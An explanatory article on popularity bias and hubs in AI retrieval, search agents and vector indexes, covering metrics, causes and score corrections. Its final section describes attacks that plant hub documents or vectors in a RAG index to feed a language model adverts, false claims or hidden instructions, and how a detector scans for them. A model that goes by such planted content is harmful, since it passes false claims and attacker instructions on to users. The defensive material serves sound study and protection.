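# Hubs and popularity bias in AI retrieval, search and tool use

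## What counts as a popularity shortcut, and where it can enter

Popularity bias is the tendency of a ranking or recommendation system to favour items that are already popular. It is an old problem in recommender systems, which suggest films, songs and products, and it also affects AI systems that look things up before they answer. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using both documents the system fetches for the question and what the model learned in training. A search agent also decides when to search, what to search for and which tools to call. At each of these points, the system narrows a very large stock of material to the few items that shape the answer, and it can select an item because that item is central, famous or heavily cited.

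A popularity shortcut occurs when a system favors a source or tool because it is popular or central, more than its relevance and reliability justify. The main difficulty is judging how much preference is justified, because popular sources are often good ones.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks a search agent which small hotels in Graz, Austria, have a step-free room, and the best source is a list that a local disability association keeps on a website with few visitors.

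The agent first decides whether to search, and agents differ widely in how often they do. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Without a search, an agent answers from its training data, where a large hotel chain is likely to appear far more often than a family guesthouse.

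If the agent does search, it writes queries that shorten the user's words and may add others, including names. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put Italian consumer questions that named no brand to three AI search engines. They then checked which of the brands in GPT-5.5's answers had already appeared in its first search query. For travel questions, 45% of the brands in the most popular fifth had, compared with 7% in the least popular fifth; for insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. GPT-5.5 writes that first query before it sees any web results, so the names must come from the model's memory. A query that names a hotel chain will mostly return pages about that chain, however well the later stages work. The bias toward popular brands can also carry over into later queries, because agents take words for them from earlier results, as Amani and colleagues found.

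Next, something has to rank the stored material. In a RAG system this is the job of the retriever, which usually works on a vector index. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, sets out the steps. The system cuts documents into chunks of roughly 100 to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meaning should lie close together. Current models commonly use between 768 and 3,072 numbers per chunk. The system embeds the query in the same way and compares it with every chunk, most often by cosine similarity:

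cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With a query at (1, 0), a document at (8, 6) scores 0.8 and a document at (3, 4) scores 0.6. The first document's vector is twice as long as the second's, but this doesn't affect the scores because the formula divides by length.

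The retriever then passes only the top-k, the k highest-ranked items for that query, to the language model. If k is 10, the model does not receive the association's list, which ranks eleventh. Lopez Fune points out that when neighbouring scores are close, a slight disturbance can reorder them. A slight advantage unrelated to hotels in Graz can do the same. Some items have such an advantage for a great many queries. These items are called hubs, and the standard way to find them is to count the test queries for which each item appears in the top-k. This count is the item's k-occurrence.

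Some systems instead follow a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the links between them. The agent might start at Graz and follow links to hotels and their facilities. But Graz also links to Austria, a high-degree entity, which means it has so many links that a search passing through it can easily end up on unrelated topics. An agent that uses the open web relies on a search engine to rank pages, and the search engine favours some pages by its own criteria.

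The agent now has a short list of results, each typically with a title, a snippet of text and a web address, and picks some of them. A well-known booking site's name can influence this choice, in addition to what the page contains. Similarly, when choosing between two hotel-search tools that do the same job, the agent may call the one with the familiar name.

Finally, the agent writes its answer and selects which pages to cite. In conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages that its searches returned, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. The cited pages came from higher-ranked domains than the returned pages as a whole. Amani and colleagues interpret this as a preference for authoritative sources, but they ranked domains with Tranco, which measures popularity, so the finding fits a preference for popular sources just as well. They also found that between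 14% and 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. An answer could therefore take the fact about the step-free room from the association's list but cite a booking site. Tracing a claim to the page that supplied it requires the whole provenance trail, the record that links each claim to the pages searched, read and cited.

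### Three kinds of popularity

People use "popular" for at least three different properties in this field, and they come apart.

An item can be central in embedding space. *HypRAG* (2026) describes how a document near the centre of the embedding distribution is close to all the others, so it comes up whatever the query. The document doesn't need to be popular with readers. A paragraph of stock hotel prose about a comfortable stay in a convenient location, on a site that nobody visits, could lie close to every hotel query. Centrality also depends on the embedding model, so the same paragraph may not be central under another model.

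The number of links an entity has in a graph depends on what the graph's builders chose to record. In a graph of places, a time zone might have links to thousands of towns, even though it is not a famous or widely cited source.

A source or brand can also be famous or much cited. Fame and citations depend on people and documents outside the system, and researchers measure them there. Monaco and colleagues, for example, used the average number of monthly Google searches for a brand's name in Italy. A famous source is not necessarily central. The text of a world-famous hotel's wine list is so specific that it may reach the top-k for almost no queries.

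Austria has a high degree and is also famous, so the two properties can occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, rescaling the similarity scores in a vector index won't stop a language model from favoring a known brand name in the results it receives.

### Measuring concentration

All three kinds of popularity show up in the same way, with a few items taking a large share of the places. For example, if ten queries each retrieve ten chunks from a set of ten documents, one document might take 55 of the 100 slots and the other nine might take 5 each.

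The simplest measure is the top share, the percentage of slots that go to the most frequent document, which is 55% here. Studies with many sources often report the share of the top ten instead.

The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution. It runs from 0, when all items have equal counts, towards 1, when one item has all the counts. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) calculates it by averaging the absolute difference in counts over all ordered pairs of documents, including each document paired with itself, then dividing by twice the mean count. Here the average difference is 9 and the mean count is 10, so the coefficient is 9 / (2 × 10) = 0.45. Researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure uneven access to documents long before search used neural embeddings, as *With Argus Eyes* (2026) recounts.

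The effective number of sources is one over the sum of the squared shares. In the example, the sum is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325, and 1/0.325 is about 3.1. The retriever draws on ten documents, but the concentration is the same as if it used about three equally. Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl index. Its minimum is 1/n for n items, so *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) rescales it to start at zero, which turns 0.325 into 0.25. The drawback of rescaling is that two equally used sources get the same score, zero, as ten.

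The measures can disagree, as two variations on the example show.

| How the 100 slots fall | Top share | Gini coefficient | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document has 55, nine have 5 each | 55% | 0.45 | 3.1 |
| The same, with 90 further documents that have none | 55% | 0.945 | 3.1 |
| Two documents have 50 each | 50% | 0 | 2 |

The analyst has to decide whether to include items that never appear, and this choice can double the Gini coefficient without any change in what the system retrieves. Including them makes sense for a vector index, because anti-hubs, the items that appear in the top-k for almost no query, are part of the problem. On the open web, nobody can list every page a search might have returned, so Gini coefficients for citations normally cover only sources that appear at least once. They can then fail to show that a system uses few sources, as in the last row.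 *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reported a similar case, in which Gemini and Grok had lower Gini coefficients than traditional search engines but returned fewer sources.

### Why concentration proves nothing by itself

Some documents are relevant to more questions than others, and a retriever that ranks well will distribute slots unevenly for that reason alone. If the document with 55 slots is the official register of accessible hotels in Graz, for example, 55 may be too few.

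Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, argue that a Gini coefficient over a whole collection can penalise a good retriever, and they propose measuring it within groups of related queries. They tested five ranking systems on about 101,000 real Bing queries and 8.8 million passages. Over the whole collection, a learned retriever called SPLADE spread its results most evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.39 against 0.47 for BM25, a classic word-matching method. When they sorted the queries into 5,000 groups by meaning, SPLADE's average within the groups was 0.31, the highest and therefore most uneven of the five. SPLADE was also the most accurate system, so the collection-wide figures do not show the penalty they warn of. The results do show that a system can rank as the most even over a whole collection and the least even within groups of related queries.

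Web search also deliberately treats popularity as evidence of quality. *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) presented Google as a prototype that relied heavily on the structure of hypertext to give better results than existing engines. In link-based ranking, a page ranks higher when other pages link to it, especially if those pages rank highly themselves, because a link suggests that someone thought the page worth pointing to. Clicks also count. In the antitrust case against Google, a US federal court described data on users' searches and clicks as "raw material that Google uses to improve search services", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. An agent that searches the web therefore receives results already ranked partly by popularity. If it then adds its own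 preference for famous names, it counts much of the same evidence twice.

A raw figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* found that Google's referrals to websites were about three and a half times as concentrated as ChatGPT's on the rescaled Herfindahl index, so a high figure for an AI system does not necessarily mean that it is worse than what people used before.

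### The counterfactual test

The question at every stage is whether the system would still choose the item if the item's popularity changed but its relevance and content did not.

The test is fairly easy to run when a source has a name. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) paired search results that met the same requirements of a request, one from a site the model tended to favour and one from a site it tended to avoid. They swapped the site names and web addresses but left the titles and contents unchanged. All 12 models chose an item more often when it carried the favoured site's name and address, by 19 to 65 percentage points in shopping and by 2.5 to 24 points in hotel searches, though a few of the smaller hotel differences could be due to chance.

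The same researchers showed how a model can acquire such a habit. They trained three small models to choose between two products labelled with invented shop names. One name went with the better product in 80% of the training pairs. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when the products were equally good and the name was no longer a useful clue, up from about half the time before training.

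The sources that models favour are not necessarily popular. GPT-5.4-nano avoided Amazon, the most frequent source in the shopping results, and half of the models avoided Expedia. A name swap shows a *popularity* shortcut only if one name is more popular than the other and the models favour the more popular one.

Monaco and colleagues ran this stricter version, defining fairness as "equal rank at equal content". Four models ranked five product pages, and the researchers changed only the names on one of them. The page ranked 0.19 positions higher under a little-known real brand than under an invented one. The difference between a better-known and a less-known real brand was 0.05 positions, too small to distinguish from chance. Rank at this stage therefore depended on whether the model recognized the brand at all, which they call familiarity, but not clearly on how famous it was. Yet the AI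 search engines in the same study mentioned popular brands more often. Fame may have entered at another stage, such as the first query, so finding no popularity bias at one stage does not rule it out at the others.

Centrality is harder to change because a document's position in a vector index can be moved only by editing its text or replacing the embedding model. The nearest equivalent is to correct the document's score for its closeness to unrelated queries and see whether it keeps its ranking. In a graph, one can discount links that are irrelevant to the question.

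Even a clear positive result shows only that the choice depends on popularity. A name can carry real information that the text lacks. When a product page gave no price, some agents in the study by Song and colleagues justified choosing a favoured shop because it is usually cheap, which will be true of some shops. Calling the dependence a shortcut also requires checking how reliable the source is.

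## Finding and correcting hubs in a vector index

An audit for hubs needs the index, the embedding model and a set of queries like those users send. The auditor runs every query and records the k-occurrence N_k(d) of each document d.

The counts always add up to k times the number of queries. Every extra slot that goes to a hub is taken from another item, so an index with strong hubs will also have anti-hubs. The audit report should give the skewness of the counts, the largest counts, and the share of items with a count of zero.

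Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, used skewness to measure how far a few items run ahead of the rest:

S = average of (N_k(d) − μ)³ / σ³

Here μ is the mean count and σ the standard deviation, both over all items in the index. Skewness is 0 when the counts lie symmetrically around the mean, and it rises as the tail of high counts gets longer. In the earlier example, where one document takes 55 of 100 slots and nine take 5 each, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 15 and the average cubed deviation is 9,000. The skewness is therefore 9,000 / 15³, or about 2.67.

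Skewness is a poor summary on its own. If the leading document had 19 slots and the other nine had 9 each, the skewness would still be 2.67, because the formula divides out the size of the lead. Adding 90 documents that no query retrieved to the original example would raise its skewness to 8.9. Comparing skewness between indexes of different sizes is therefore unsafe, and a report of skewness should also include the largest counts.

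Reading the 20 or so biggest hubs with the queries that retrieved them also helps distinguish useful pages, such as the official hotel register, from boilerplate and texts an attacker planted.

### Choosing queries, k and a sample

Chance alone makes retrieval counts somewhat uneven. If the retriever filled its result slots at random and each item received λ slots on average, a share of about e^(−λ) of the items would receive none, and the skewness of the counts would be about 1/√λ. With λ = 1, 37% of the items would go unretrieved and the skewness would be 1. A test with few queries will therefore find many apparent anti-hubs in any system. An index of 100,000 items with k = 10 needs 50,000 queries to raise λ to 5, where chance would leave fewer than 1% of the items unretrieved. Big hubs show up with far fewer queries, since an item that appears for 1% of queries should turn up about 50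 times in a test of 5,000.

The best queries are a random sample from the system's own log. Repeated queries should be kept to measure what users receive, but removed to examine the index. A narrow set of queries distorts the results. In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) used descriptions of film scenes to look for hubs in a general video collection. The descriptions retrieved only a small subset of the videos, so these queries could not show which of the others were hubs.

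The auditor should set k to the number of items the system passes to the language model. If a second model re-ranks a longer list first, the auditor should also count with k set to the length of that list, because an item that misses it cannot reach the language model.

A new system has no query log. One substitute is to use each document as a query and count how often each one appears among the other documents' nearest neighbours. Radovanović and colleagues originally defined k-occurrence this way. Documents are not worded like questions, so the hubs may differ somewhat from those found with real queries. The count also takes a lot of computation because it compares every item with every other, which means up to a trillion comparisons for a million chunks.

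Dong, Zeng and colleagues, in *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling*, reduce this work with an algorithm called SamHub. It draws a random sample of s items and finds their nearest neighbours in the whole collection. The s items that appear most often among those neighbours become candidates. SamHub then finds the nearest candidates to each item in the collection and returns the candidates that appear most often. For n items, this takes about 2sn comparisons, instead of n² for the full count.

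Weak hubs need a much larger sample size s than strong ones. For k = 1, Dong and colleagues show that a sample of about 2 ln(n)/p will very probably make the largest hub a candidate, where p is the share of neighbour lists that contain it. With a million items and a hub in 1% of the lists, that is about 2,760 items. On a data set of 51,116 items with a skewness of 71, a 2% sample found all ten of the largest hubs. On 899 time series with a skewness of 2.5, a 20% sample found only seven of the ten. In a timing test on the larger data set, SamHub was 139 times as fast as the exact count. SamHub cannot measure the share of anti-hubs, because its second pass counts appearances only for candidates.

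### Why hubs arise

Hubs appear even in random data if each item's vector has enough dimensions (numbers). Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The skewness of these counts was 0.12 with 3 dimensions, 2.1 with 20 and 19.2 with 100.

Part of the explanation is that distances concentrate, which means that all pairs of points come to lie at almost the same distance from each other. Lopez Fune derives this for random vectors with m independent coordinates. The squared distance between two points is a sum of m contributions, one per coordinate. As m grows, the average distance grows in proportion to √m while the spread around it stays roughly constant, so that

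spread / average distance ≈ σ / (2μ√m)

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of a single coordinate's contribution. For normally distributed coordinates this works out at 0.71/√m, which is 7% in 100 dimensions and 2.6% in 768. The nearest neighbour is then only slightly nearer than many other points, and a small constant advantage can decide the ranking.

Points near the centre of the data have such an advantage. In 100 dimensions, a typical point from a standard normal distribution lies about 10 units from the centre, and a point two standard deviations closer lies at about 8.6. A point at distance r from the centre is typically √(r² + 100) from the other points, so the typical point is about 14.1 from them and the central one about 13.2. In three dimensions, the same gap is 0.6. Radovanović and colleagues proved that the gap keeps widening as the dimension grows, once the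 dimension is large enough. The spread of the distances hardly changes, so the gap also grows relative to the spread.

Their random points followed this pattern closely. The rank correlation between a point's k-occurrence and its distance from the centre was −0.05 in three dimensions and −0.87 in 100 dimensions. In three dimensions, 10,000 points fill the space densely enough for each to have close neighbours. In high dimensions, the region around the centre is almost empty, and most points lie in a thin shell far from it. The hubs are the few points on the inner side of the shell, while anti-hubs lie on the outer side, far from all other points.

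### Intrinsic dimension and uneven directions

The entries in a real data set's vectors depend on one another, so the data has fewer effective dimensions than each vector has entries. The number of effective dimensions is called the intrinsic dimension. Across 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of entries per vector and 0.80 with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension.

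They also tested the connection directly by shuffling the values within each column of a data set, which keeps each column's distribution but destroys the links between columns. One set of handwritten digits had 216 numbers per item and an estimated intrinsic dimension of only 8.5. Shuffling raised its skewness from 0.8 to 5.5.

Shorter embeddings are therefore not an easy remedy. Cutting vectors from 3,072 numbers to 768 will do little about hubs if the intrinsic dimension is well below 768, and cutting further starts to discard information. Bogolin and colleagues varied the embedding size in their video search and found that a hub correction improved results by about the same amount at each size, which suggests the hubs remained.

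Real data also falls into clusters, and hubs tend to be near the cluster centres. For the digits, k-occurrence had a correlation of only −0.11 with distance from the overall centre, but −0.69 with distance from the nearest cluster's centre. A travel index could have one hub among its hotel pages and another among its museum pages, with neither near the centre of the whole index.

Cosine similarity can affect whether hubs appear, because it compares only directions. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs using cosine similarity on normally distributed points. Such points spread evenly in all directions around zero, so no direction is central.

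Embeddings of real text are usually less evenly spread and lean towards a shared direction. Lopez Fune shows that such a lean inflates similarity, so that even unrelated vectors have a high cosine when their coordinates average above zero. For coordinates from a Poisson distribution with mean 3, the cosine of two unrelated vectors settles near 9/12, or 0.75, however many dimensions there are. A document's average cosine with a set of queries depends on how closely it points towards the average query direction, so documents that point that way have an advantage across the set.

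### What random vectors leave out

In 2026, Lopez Fune tested these effects over a much wider range of dimensions, from 2 to 10,000, with 500 random points from each of seven distributions. Both the Gini coefficient and the skewness of the neighbour counts rose with the dimension. After a small disturbance to the vectors, the top result also changed more often in high dimensions, and the top-k sets before and after overlapped less.

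Another experiment simulated RAG by checking whether a designated relevant item appeared in the top-k results. The success rate fell as the dimension rose. Lopez Fune treats these failures as a proxy for the risk of hallucination, but no language model wrote answers in the experiment, so it is evidence only about missed documents.

Random vectors of this kind overstate the problem in at least one respect. Their coordinates are independent, so their intrinsic dimension is as high as the vector length allows, and the shuffled digits show how much that matters. An embedding model is also trained to place questions near their answers, which gives the right document an advantage that random data lacks. The sample of 500 points is also very small for a space of 10,000 dimensions. Lopez Fune accepts that the structure of real text could either strengthen the effects or partly offset them. The experiments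 still establish that hubs can arise without any flaw in the embedding model or the documents. Determining how serious they are in a particular index requires a count on that index.

### A count on real passages

*HypRAG* includes such a count, made with 6,980 queries, k = 10 and 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a collection built around real search queries. It compared three ways of pooling, the step in which an embedding model merges the vectors of a text's tokens into one vector.

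CLS pooling uses only the vector of one special token, while mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens. *HypRAG* introduces a third method, a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens far from the centre so that the result does not drift inwards. *HypRAG* applied CLS pooling and the weighted average in HyTE-FH, a model that works in hyperbolic space, which is curved and has more and more room further out. The mean-pooling model, EucBERT, used ordinary flat space.

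With CLS pooling, 97.45% of the 100,000 passages never appeared in any top ten. The 6,980 queries had only 69,800 top-ten slots between them, so at least 30.2% of the passages would have gone unretrieved with any model. Random allocation would have left out about 50%.

| | Skewness | Never retrieved | Passages sharing the 69,800 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyTE-FH, CLS pooling | 141.4 | 97.45% | 2,550 |
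| EucBERT, mean pooling | 71.3 | 74.30% | 25,700 |
| HyTE-FH, outward-weighted pooling | 17.0 | 61.60% | 38,400 |
| Random allocation | 1.2 | 49.8% | 50,200 |
| Most even allocation possible | −0.9 | 30.2% | 69,800 |

The best of the three models leaves out 12 percentage points more than the random baseline, and the worst leaves out 48 points more. The skewness figures are further from chance, with even the lowest about 14 times the random value.

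Also, few passages in the collection are relevant to any test query. If each query has one right passage and no two queries share one, only 6,980 passages, or 7% of the collection, are the right answer to any query. A perfect retriever would rank each of them first and still have nine slots per query to fill with other passages. Most of the "never retrieved" figure therefore reflects how a model distributes these fillers, which matters much less than whether it finds the right passage.

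On the same assumption, the CLS model, which returns only 2,550 different passages, can find the right one for at most 2,550 of the 6,980 queries, or 37%. The other two models return enough different passages to answer every query, so their counts alone don't show that they failed on any.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of hyperbolic space. HyTE-FH had the highest skewness with one pooling method and the lowest with another, so hyperbolic space does not prevent hubs by itself. On MTEB, a broad set of tests for embedding models, HyTE-FH with the new pooling averaged 56.4 and EucBERT 54.1, while their skewness differed fourfold.

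*HypRAG* gives an example of how a hub can spoil an answer. For a question about the guide to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant, in a television manual, the retriever GTE returned general passages about picture quality, smart-home connections and antennas. The language model then replied that the context did not mention the guide. *HypRAG* reports that GTE returned the same generic documents for every question in this data set. That claim is hard to reconcile with GTE's average answer-relevance score of 0.69 out of 1 on the same manual, so the example is better evidence of how a hub affects an answer than of how often this happens.

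### Correcting the scores

Replacing the embedding model means embedding every document again. Other corrections need less computation because they keep the existing vectors and lower the scores of items that are close to almost everything.

Centring is the simplest correction. With vectors of length one, subtracting the average query from every query lowers each document's score by its average similarity to the queries, so the most central documents lose the most. Subtracting the average document from every document instead lowers all the scores for a given query by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change unless the vectors are then rescaled to equal length.

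Centring takes almost no computation, but it may not help. When Bogolin and colleagues tried a centring method on video search, the share of queries with the right video in first place fell from 15.0% to 14.4%. This may be because an adjustment based on one overall average can miss a hub at the centre of a single cluster.

A hub is among the nearest neighbours of thousands of items, but only k of them can be among its own k nearest neighbours. Mutual proximity, described in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012), uses this asymmetry. It scores a pair of items x and y by the share of the collection that is farther from x than y is and also farther from y than x is.

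In a collection of 1,000 documents, a hub might be closer to x than 980 of the documents are, while only 400 documents are farther from the hub than x is. The score is the share of documents that meet both conditions, so this pair can score at most 0.40. If another document is closer to x than 970 of the others are, and 960 documents are farther from it than x is, at least 930 must meet both conditions. That pair scores at least 0.93, even though the hub is closer to x.

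An exact calculation needs the distances between all pairs of items. If each item's distances roughly follow a known distribution, such as the normal, storing their mean and standard deviation is enough. Schnitzer and colleagues also describe local scaling, which divides the distance between two items by the typical distances around each. They report an image search in which a correction of this type reduced the top-ten appearances of the most frequent image from 1,062 to 54.

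### Querybank normalisation and CSLS

Both of those methods compare items with other items. A retriever compares queries with documents, and querybank normalisation fits that case better. The operator keeps a bank of past or typical queries, calculates how similar each document is to them, and marks down the documents that are similar to many. Bogolin and colleagues showed that several older methods follow this scheme, among them cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which came from work on translating words between languages:

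CSLS(q, d) = 2cos(q, d) − r(q) − r(d)

Here r(d) is the average cosine between the document and its K closest queries in the bank, and r(q) is the average cosine between the query and its K closest documents. Suppose r(q) is 0.60. A hub with a cosine of 0.72 with the query and an r(d) of 0.70 scores 1.44 − 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.14. The right document has a cosine of 0.70 with the query and an r(d) of 0.50, so it scores 1.40 − 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.30. CSLS therefore ranks the right document above the hub, whereas plain cosine would rank the hub first.

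The reversal comes entirely from r(d), because r(q) is the same for all documents for any one query. r(q) matters only when someone compares scores between queries, for instance to set a minimum score. Like centring, CSLS subtracts an average similarity, but it averages over only the document's closest queries, so it can catch a hub that is central to one cluster.

The inverted softmax does a similar job by division:

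score(q, d) = exp(β cos(q, d)) / Σ exp(β cos(b, d))

The sum runs over all the queries b in the bank, so a document that matches many of them has a large denominator. The constant β controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the score. At β = 20, the value that worked best in most of the video tests, a lead of 0.02 in cosine multiplies the numerator by about 1.5. A hub with that lead over another document ranks below it if the hub's denominator is more than about 1.5 times as large.

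Bogolin and colleagues tested these corrections mainly on searches for videos by caption. On the MSR-VTT benchmark, one model put the right video first for 14.9% of queries. Correcting with a bank of 60,000 training captions raised this to 17.3%, and using the test captions instead raised it to 17.5%, so the correction hardly depends on knowing users' queries in advance. Across their other models and tasks, the gains ranged from 0.3 percentage points in a search for product images to 5.9 points in a search for captions that match a video.

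The correction reduced hubs. In a test with 1,000 film clips and one description of each, the skewness fell from 0.72 to 0.32, which is about what random allocation would give with ten slots per clip.

Most of the computation happens in advance. With a million documents and a bank of 5,000 queries, the operator has to calculate five billion similarities once. CSLS and the inverted softmax then need only one stored number per document, and a new document needs to be compared only with the bank. For CSLS, an engineer can build that number, r(d), into an index that ranks by dot product. The engineer adds −r(d) to each document vector as an extra coordinate, then doubles each query vector and adds a matching coordinate of 1. Otherwise the system should retrieve a longer list, perhaps the top 100, and correct the scores there. If it corrects only the top ten, it can't recover a document that a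 hub has pushed down to eleventh place.

### Where correction does harm

A bank of the wrong queries can make results worse than no correction. Bogolin and colleagues repeated the MSR-VTT test with banks of 5,000 queries from different sources. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the right video ranked first, which was 14.9% without correction.

| Source of the 5,000 queries | CSLS | Inverted softmax | Dynamic inverted softmax |
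|---|---|---|---|
| Captions from the same collection | 16.8 | 17.1 | 17.0 |
| Captions from a similar collection | 16.5 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Descriptions of film scenes | 13.4 | 11.6 | 14.9 |
| Same collection, captions that retrieve the fewest different videos | 14.4 | 12.3 | 14.9 |

The last column shows their own safer, dynamic version. It corrects the scores for a query only if the item that would rank first without correction is also the top result for at least one query in the bank. Otherwise, the bank has no evidence about that item, and the original ranking stands. With good banks, the dynamic version performed about as well as the others, and with bad ones it fell back to the uncorrected result.

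A subtler danger is that these methods penalize any item that is close to many queries, even when it is relevant to them. The penalty is reasonable in MSR-VTT, where every video has about 20 captions and is therefore the right answer about equally often. But in a document store, some pages are relevant to far more questions than others.

Suppose an official hotel register has a cosine of 0.80 with a question, and an r(d) of 0.75 because it suits so many questions. With r(q) at 0.60 as before, its CSLS score is 1.60 − 0.60 − 0.75 = 0.25, which ranks it below the document that scored 0.30 with a cosine of only 0.70. If the register is the best source, the correction has made the result worse while making the counts more even.

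Bogolin and colleagues measured their gains on searches for videos, images and sounds, not on retrieval of text passages in a RAG system. Before adopting a correction, an operator should therefore test it on queries whose right documents people have already identified, and keep those queries out of the bank. It makes sense to report accuracy separately for two groups of documents. Accuracy on documents that answer many of the test queries shows whether the correction is demoting good hubs, and accuracy on those that answer only one shows whether it is recovering documents that bad hubs had displaced.

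## Detecting hubs planted by an attacker

The hubs described so far arise by accident. A planted hub is an item that an attacker adds to an index so that the retriever returns it for many unrelated queries. In a hotel index, it could give the language model the same advert, false claim or hidden instruction whether the user asks about step-free rooms, parking or breakfast.

The attacker needs a way to add material, and many systems provide one by taking in web pages, user uploads or support tickets. One document can do damage once a system retrieves it. *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised*, by Chang, Habler and Narajala, describes how researchers used a single document to reliably mislead Microsoft 365 Copilot into giving false facts. A planted hub would affect the answers to many more questions.

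### How far one item can reach

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, planted single images in a system that finds pictures by caption. They used 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions from MS COCO, and ImageBind, a model that embeds both text and images. On average over 100 trials, the planted image ranked first for 21,136 captions. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102.

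The attacker in this test knew the embedding model and had 100 of the test captions. With less knowledge, the results varied enormously.

| What the attacker has | Captions for which the planted image ranks first |
|---|---|
| The embedding model and 100 of the test captions | about 85% |
| 100 captions and a close relative of the model | 76% to 77% |
| 100 captions and only more distant models | 0.1% to 0.2% |
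| The model, but captions from other collections | 5% to 36% |

The type of search matters too. When the queries were photographs of birds, the planted image ranked first for only 5.5% of queries. It reached the top ten for 88%, but the collection held just 200 images, so the top ten made up 5% of it.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that caption search is more vulnerable because embedding models place text and images in separate regions. A photograph and its own caption had an average cosine similarity of only 0.311, while a planted image averaged 0.392 with all the captions. Most RAG systems compare text with text, so the figure of 21,136 is a poor guide to the effect of one planted document in those systems.

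A single planted item also takes only one slot per query. It cut the share of captions that retrieved the right photograph first from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share that retrieved it in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. A language model that receives ten items would usually still get the right one, but with the planted item ranked above it.

### Planting many vectors at once

In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a far larger intrusion into text search, which they call the Black-Hole Attack. The attacker increases the number of vectors in the collection by 1%, adding 10,000 for a million documents.

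This attacker, given a copy of all the stored vectors, got at least one planted vector into the top ten for 46% to 94% of queries. The planted vectors filled 30% to 77% of all top-ten slots. These ranges cover three embedding models and three sets of questions, all tested with exact search. The attack worked best on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article, and worst on MS MARCO.

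An attacker who knew the embedding model and collected public questions, but had no copy of the database, sometimes did better than one who had the stored vectors. The attacker without the database filled more than 30% of the slots on 10 of 14 data sets, and 98.3% on one set of claims about climate change. In a collection of 138 million documents, this attacker filled 82% of the slots, compared with 64% for the one with the stored vectors. The attack without the database was weak on the four data sets where users' queries closely resemble the stored documents.

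All these figures are for an attacker who can write vectors directly into the index and attach any text to them. A system that accepts only text and computes the embeddings itself doesn't allow this. The danger is greatest when an outsider has write access to the database, or when the operator downloads a public data set with ready-made embeddings.

Li and colleagues note that re-embedding the whole collection removes the planted vectors, but takes too much computation to do often. An operator could instead re-embed only the documents a scan has flagged. If a stored vector is far from the one its text produces, someone has probably tampered with it.

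### How a scan works

Adversarial Hubness Detector is an open-source tool from Cisco that looks for planted hubs in an existing index. Its method starts from each item's k-occurrence (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Hubness Detector*).

The tool can draw its queries from random stored items, the centres of item clusters and real user queries. In the published tests, each scan used 5,000 random items and 5,000 cluster centres as queries, with k = 20.

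A count that leaves out real queries can miss planted hubs. Li and colleagues tried a similar count using stored documents as queries, then removed everything it flagged. On HotpotQA, this cut the planted vectors' share of the top-ten slots from 77% to 7% when the attacker had built them using the stored vectors, but only from 93% to 92% when the attacker had used public questions. The vectors built from public questions were close to questions but not to documents, so the document queries rarely retrieved them.

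Cisco's tool gives an item's appearance in search results more weight if the item ranks high or is very similar to the query. If the weight were 1/rank, for example, an item that ranked first for 100 queries would score 100, and one that ranked twentieth for 100 queries would score 5.

The tool then converts each item's score x into a z-score, which shows how far it stands above the rest:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

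MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data is normally distributed.

Suppose seven documents score 10, 14, 16, 20, 24, 26 and 200. The median is 20. The distances from it are 10, 6, 4, 0, 4, 6 and 180, and their median is 6. The last document's z-score is 180 / (1.4826 × 6), or about 20.2, which is above the tool's threshold of 5 for a potential threat. A z-score based on the mean and standard deviation would be only 2.4, because the hub raises the mean to 44 and the standard deviation to 64. Even if the hub scored 10,000, that z-score would still be about 2.4.

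The median-based formula can fail in large indexes. If more than half of the items never appear in the results, the median and the MAD of the counts are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. A scan of 10,000 queries with k = 20 returns 200,000 results, so in an index of a million documents, at least 800,000 never appear.

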